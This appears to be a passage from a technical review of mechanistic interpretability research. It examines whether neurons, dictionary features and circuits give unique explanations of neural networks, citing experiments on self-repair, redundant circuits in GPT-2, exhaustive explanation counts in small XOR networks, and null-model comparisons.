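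Agreement does not prove that a dictionary is right. In the time-of-day example, a rule that one item must point to midnight would make every run return the same dictionary, but this would be identifiability by convention, because midnight would have no more special a role in the network than before. Agreement can also come from shared starting weights. Paulo and Belrose note that an apparent match between dictionaries for neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models probably depended on the developers having used the same seed for every dictionary.

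The starting weights matter partly because what each item responds to is set early in training. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) ranked items 5% of the way through training by how consistently each responded to a single part of speech. By the end of training, those in the top tenth of that ranking had an average consistency of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 expected by chance.

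### The case for returning to neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. The AI company Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, since many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. It cited a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several groups disputed Anthropic's view in 2026, using different kinds of evidence.

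Arora and colleagues compared neurons and dictionary items as parts of a circuit, a small set of units that reproduces one behaviour of the network. In the verb task, the model completes phrases such as "The parents", and the measure m is how strongly it prefers "are" to "is". The researchers kept the units in the circuit, set all the others to their average activations, and calculated

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing kept) / (m of the full model − m with nothing kept).

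A circuit that reproduces the full preference has a faithfulness of 1. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons came close to that score, and removing the same neurons eliminated nearly all of the preference. Circuits of dictionary items needed about as many units. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 neurons for each word-piece it processes, so 200 is a tiny share. But a circuit can be small even if its neurons are hard to interpret. In the three-feature example, two neurons are enough for everything the layer does, and neither stands for a single internal feature.

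In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata and colleagues examined neurons' positive and negative activations separately in the model Qwen3-32B. They estimated that roughly 90% of these halves of neurons have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to popularise the cat-and-car neuron, thinks that apparently unrelated responses usually grow out of one another during training. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

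Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design. The improved version had the same size and training data, but 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This is good evidence that hard-to-interpret neurons are avoidable in such a network, but it doesn't show that existing language models lack them.

The essay offers its claims as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. The same summary says Cammarata now explains the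 cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape found in both. Whether that neuron has one job or two depends on whether one describes the shape or the objects.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, tested a model that sends each word-piece to a few specialised blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because most of it has nothing to do with any given neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

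inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 models, always allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each word-piece rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also points out that Goodfire had left one block untouched that is active for every word-piece. Including that block, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

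These numbers are upper limits, because the strongest activations are not necessarily the best ones to keep. They also measure something different from the verb circuit's count of 200 neurons. That circuit has to preserve only one preference, and the averaged neurons can still supply whatever the test sentences have in common, whereas the activations kept in the removal test have to preserve the model's predictions on all kinds of text. A network can therefore use a few hundred neurons for one narrow distinction and hundreds of thousands for a whole prediction. A reader can reasonably hope to examine every neuron involved in the distinction, but not every neuron needed for a complete account of the prediction.

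### What a neuron adds

Each neuron has an output vector, which is a fixed list of numbers. The network multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic interpreted these contributions as well as the inputs that activate a neuron. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers.

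In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Since the 1% figure counts cases and not neurons, a neuron that contributed different concepts on different occasions would not raise it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel, so it has one meaning judged by its output but two judged by its inputs.

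Shone and Dunlap found that facts are distributed across neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented related concepts. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. A neuron can therefore be interpretable and useful without containing everything the network represents about a subject.

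### How much of the difference would remain?

If neurons prove to be a good basis, researchers who study the same network can work from the same list of features. They don't need to train a dictionary, so differences between dictionaries no longer matter, and an ablation acts on units in the network itself. Explaining a network would then be much more like explaining a gene classifier, with neurons in place of genes.

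The features on the list would still be unlabeled. The laboratory procedure that measures a gene also identifies it, whereas neuron 2760 in layer 28 has only a position, and someone has to work out what it represents. Two people could agree that a network uses this neuron but disagree about whether to say it detects the name John or two separate topics.

The list also would not carry over to another network. A retrained gene classifier selects from the same columns as the old one, so anyone can check whether both use HMGCS2. But a retrained network has new neurons, and neuron 2760 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 2760 in the other. Researchers would have to match the neurons, as they now match dictionary items, before they could check whether both networks use the same internal feature.

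Neurons also cover only part of a language model. The running total between layers and the outputs of the attention blocks, which move information between words, have no privileged basis, so researchers looking for features there still have to find directions. Where neurons do serve as features, the problem returns in its original form, because different subsets of a fixed list of neurons may account for the same behaviour equally well.

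## Can experiments on one network show which internal features it uses?

Two sparse classifiers with different supports are different functions. Experiments on either would show what it does, but not which to prefer. Rival explanations of a neural network, by contrast, concern one function, and researchers can experiment on it by setting any activation to any value, rerunning the network and seeing whether the output changes. A few experiments may therefore resolve an ambiguity that no amount of ordinary data could.

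### Two units that are each enough

Suppose a network has a yes-or-no input and two internal units, A and B, that both copy it. The output fires if either unit is on:

Y = A or B.

When the input is 1, ablating either unit alone (setting it to 0) doesn't change the output, but ablating both stops it. Either unit is sufficient to produce the output, so neither is necessary. The same was true of the two readings in the fever monitor that used the larger one.

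The output is 0 when units A and B are both 0, and 1 for the other three settings. These four results completely describe how the output depends on A and B, so there is nothing more to discover about which unit the network uses.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this example to show how an ambiguity can still arise. If researchers test a circuit only by ablating everything outside it, as in the verb task, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only complete description. It also gives no reason to choose between {A} and {B}, because swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged.

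Experiments on one network can show which internal features it uses if they change one unit at a time. The table gives each circuit's prediction on the assumption that every unit outside the circuit stays at 0.

| Experiment | Network | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
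| Input 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows fit all three circuits, and the other four leave only {A, B}.

This is a case of overdetermination, in which several mechanisms inside one system are each sufficient for the same output. It differs from underspecification, in which the evidence supports several models equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends addressing underspecification by restricting which explanations are allowed, for example by limiting their complexity. It recommends addressing overdetermination by asking more questions about the system, usually through more targeted interventions. As long as one candidate explanation gives the correct answer to every question, further questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit.

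The first remedy may not be enough, since the two breast-lesion scores both met the same five-feature limit. The second soon requires a huge number of experiments, because two on-off units have four settings but 30 have more than a billion. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish the pathways in a large network.

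### Backups and counterweights

Ablating one part of a language model can change what other parts do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with seven billion weights as it completed factual statements. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer and made up for part of the loss. Google DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, so practice at coping with missing neurons cannot explain this compensation.

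In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of self-repair in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and must continue it with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads. In the intact model, the right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three main heads lowers this lead only to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

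Ablating one head at a time can therefore make both main heads and their backups look unimportant. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit if researchers score each unit separately in the intact network. Their method ablates each head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and looks for heads whose effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, so the method was responding to which heads were removed rather than to damage in general.

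Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair can happen without a backup unit switching on. Suppose one unit adds 10 points to the score for the right answer, and a later unit reads the first one's output and subtracts 4, for a total of 6. Ablating the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The later unit seems to have repaired 4 points of damage, yet it follows the same rule as before. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

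The researchers looked for counterweights in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons' signal in steps from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer, rather than just ablating the neurons. A counterweight should respond in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on should show no response at first and then jump. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably: 52 opposed the signal, as counterweights do, and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a typical error of 9% of the response range.

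Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 units for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the units are not a representative sample. They also acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line. But the results are good evidence against a sudden switch in these units. McGrath and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, when late layers that normally lowered the score of the favoured answer lowered it less after an ablation.

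A single ablation can give the same result whether the network has a second mechanism sufficient to produce the answer or a counterweight that stops opposing the answer. Only the sufficient mechanism is a case of overdetermination. GPT-2's backup heads don't fit either description neatly. They contributed before any ablation and contributed more as more of the main heads were ablated, so they don't look like a dormant mechanism that switches on. But their total contribution was positive throughout, so they did more than stop opposing the answer.

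### Every explanation of a tiny network

In these experiments, researchers already knew roughly which parts to examine. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations would pass the usual tests if all were tried. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for an exhaustive search.

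They followed two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to describe every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in all.

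One neuron can match several gates, depending on which activations we choose to count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if the cutoff for "on" is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both". A researcher proposes that certain neurons hold the result of one step, such as "at least one input is 1", and tests this with an interchange intervention:

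1. Run the network on one input and record the activations of those neurons.
2. Run it on a second input, but insert the recorded activations.
3. Check that the output is what the algorithm would give if someone made the same swap in that step's result.

Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found that 159 minimal mappings between algorithm steps and neurons passed every such test. They call a mapping minimal if no broader mapping already covers it. Both algorithms had mappings that passed, so the tests did not show which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

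Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These networks computed various logic gates, not only XOR. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

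Training one network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decline because a network with more to compute should have less spare capacity.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big to search completely, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three neurons or fewer, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Attaching any of these to the complete first part of the network gives a circuit for the whole task, so the full network has at least 3,209.

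### How many of these explanations conflict?

A perfect circuit is a subnetwork that can do the task alone. A network can contain more than one, so all 85 could be correct partial descriptions of the same network. They conflict only if someone presents each as the way the whole network computes XOR. The total also counts two circuits separately when they differ only by one harmless connection.

Méloux and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that explanations can coexist when they answer different questions or simplify in different ways, so they held both the question and the kind of simplification fixed. They call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is fair to the many researchers who write about "the circuit" for a task. But it makes {A} and {B} incompatible, even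 though "A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" are both true.

Some rival interpretations differ only in states that the network never reaches. In one circuit with 24 interpretations, two neurons feed the output. Under two of the interpretations, the first neuron is off exactly when the inputs differ, and the second is off exactly when both inputs are 1. One of these interpretations makes the output fire whenever the first neuron is off. The other also requires the second neuron to be on. They disagree only when both neurons are off, which never happens in normal operation because inputs that differ can't both be 1. A researcher could force both neurons off and check whether the output fires, which would rule out at least one of the two interpretations.

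Running a circuit with the rest of the network removed shows what it can do alone, but not what it does when the whole network is active. The 159 mappings are stronger evidence of ambiguity than circuits tested in isolation, because the interchange tests kept the whole network running.

Another reason for caution is that XOR has only four input combinations and therefore 16 possible output patterns, so a subnetwork computing an arbitrary function has a fair chance of computing XOR. A realistic task has far more cases to get right, so fewer subnetworks should pass by luck. The decline from one task to four fits this, but the growth with network size suggests the opposite for larger networks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to show why.

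They also doubt that simplicity would solve the problem. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they see no good reason to dismiss a completely different candidate for having one extra neuron. They suggest looking to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a complicated one. Under this theory, an explanation must account for all the states of the network and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. The circuit {A} would fail because setting B to 1 turns on the output.

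The problem may not need solving. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network. Similarly, physicists don't need to reject either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, because the two predict the same motions even though they describe different underlying quantities.

This reply works when the rival explanations have the same implications for everything people want to predict or control, but {A} and {B} have different ones. Someone who relied on {A} would ablate A to try to stop the output, and the output would continue. So a pragmatist who cares about control has a practical reason to reject both {A} and {B} in favour of {A, B}. Two logic-gate descriptions that differ only in an unreachable state are more like the two kinds of mechanics, at least until someone intervenes to put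 the network in that state.

### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but a few examples are enough to show that a circuit is not unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 for the task with Mary and John. They trained a mask that keeps a small share of the connections between the model's components and sets the signals along the rest to zero. Then they trained a second mask with an added penalty for reusing connections from the first.

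The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those used by either. Twenty circuits found this way had an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 of the 7,382 connections they used appeared in every circuit. Pairs of circuits for other standard tasks overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that this differs from self-repair because all these circuits are active during normal operation, rather than only after a failure. But one of their own measurements suggests that the two circuits are not independent mechanisms like A and B. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing would give. The second circuit is always right when it runs alone, but it did not keep the damaged model accurate, even with more than 90% of its connections still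 in place. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

The amount of overlap also depended on what the circuits had to reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the search rewarded only choosing the right name. This rose to 34% when the circuits had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary. Chen, Jin and colleagues think the stricter requirement keeps connections that have nothing to do with the task. They may be right, but overlap would also be expected to rise if the stricter requirement ruled out some of the alternative circuits.

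Some rival circuits may describe different mechanisms that researchers have grouped under one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as versions with different sentence structures. Each circuit also worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Chen, Jin and colleagues found a similar effect. Three connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy on their own, and when the team excluded all three, it could not find a circuit for the whole task with more than 80% accuracy. But after splitting the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, the team found accurate circuits for each group without those connections.

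The size of a circuit's components also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are more specific to a task but vary between examples of it.

### Corrupting and restoring

Researchers normally start with a working network and corrupt one unit at a time, for example by giving it the activation it would have on a different text. They can find more of the relevant parts by also running the experiment in reverse, starting with every unit corrupted and restoring one at a time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, recommend combining the two methods because each misses parts that the other finds.

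| How the output depends on two units | Corrupt one unit in the working network | Restore one unit in the corrupted network |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | No change | Output returns |
| Both are needed (AND) | Output disappears | No change |
| Their effects add up | Output weakens | Output partly returns |

A connection that matters only in the restoring test probably belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters only in the corrupting test probably belongs to an AND gate. If a connection matters in both tests, its effect probably adds to those of other connections. This method can misclassify connections if one test is more sensitive than the other, so Chen, Yang and colleagues propose a way to check that the two are comparable. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often linked different functions that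 the task required.

The table also shows why the order of testing can determine which circuit a researcher finds. Suppose a search method tests A first. Ablating A has no effect, so the method discards it. B is now necessary, so the method keeps it. If the method had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Chen, Jin and colleagues observed this kind of dependence in GPT-2 when they changed the arbitrary order in which a popular search method tested the attention heads in each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in every circuit.

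Even the combined test can miss units if it examines them one at a time. Suppose an output fires when at least two of three units are on. Corrupting one unit leaves two on, and restoring one when all three are off leaves only one on, so neither changes the output. The three connections in GPT-2 resemble the corruption case. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, worse than guessing. This is puzzling because the three connections form a single chain from input to output, so removing one should already break it, but the result still shows that testing only one connection at a time can mislead.

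### Comparing with random networks

Better interventions do not help if a method would find an explanation in any network. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for chance, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

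The paper proposes repeating each analysis on null models, which are versions of the network that lack the mechanism in question. The simplest is an untrained copy with random weights, like the control for probes. If the method produces explanations that fit B null models, and m of them fit at least as well as the explanation of the real network, the p-value is

(1 + m) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

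In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. A third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The word embeddings already explained about 45% of the variation before the first layer. Random layers reduced this to 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained model had therefore added some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with chance would suggest.

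Comparing a network with null models can identify explanations that would fit almost anything, but it cannot distinguish between two good ones. A network with random weights would rarely contain a unit that copies the input and activates the output, so {A} and {B} would both pass this test easily.

### Comparing networks without choosing an explanation

If a network has many valid explanations, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work in the same way than to say what that way is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, do this by comparing families of networks instead of individual circuits. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test approximates this in three steps:

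1. For each of the two networks, make alternative versions by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should not affect how the network does the task.
2. Check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own alternative versions than to those of the other network. Activations are close if a linear transformation can turn one set into the other with little error.
3. Calculate a score that is 1 if a network is as likely to be closer to the other network as to its own versions, and 0 if it is always closer to its own versions.

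The first test used networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It covered six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks made for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms had an average score of 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflected how similar the algorithms were.

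Sun and Toneva then applied the method to the task with Mary and John. Earlier studies had found that two GPT-2 models use the same circuit, and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. The scores largely agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and they are not sure why. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn about this task to one with 2.8 billion.

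They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the similarity of two networks' activations limits how different their interpretations can be. One assumption is that activations retain the relevant information about the circuit. The limit is loose when an interpretation is so general that very different networks can implement it.

The test still depends on the starting circuit, because researchers use it to decide which components they can safely change. In the network with two sufficient units, someone who started with the circuit {A} would treat B as irrelevant. They could then set B to 1 and count the result as an equivalent network, even though its output would fire on every input.
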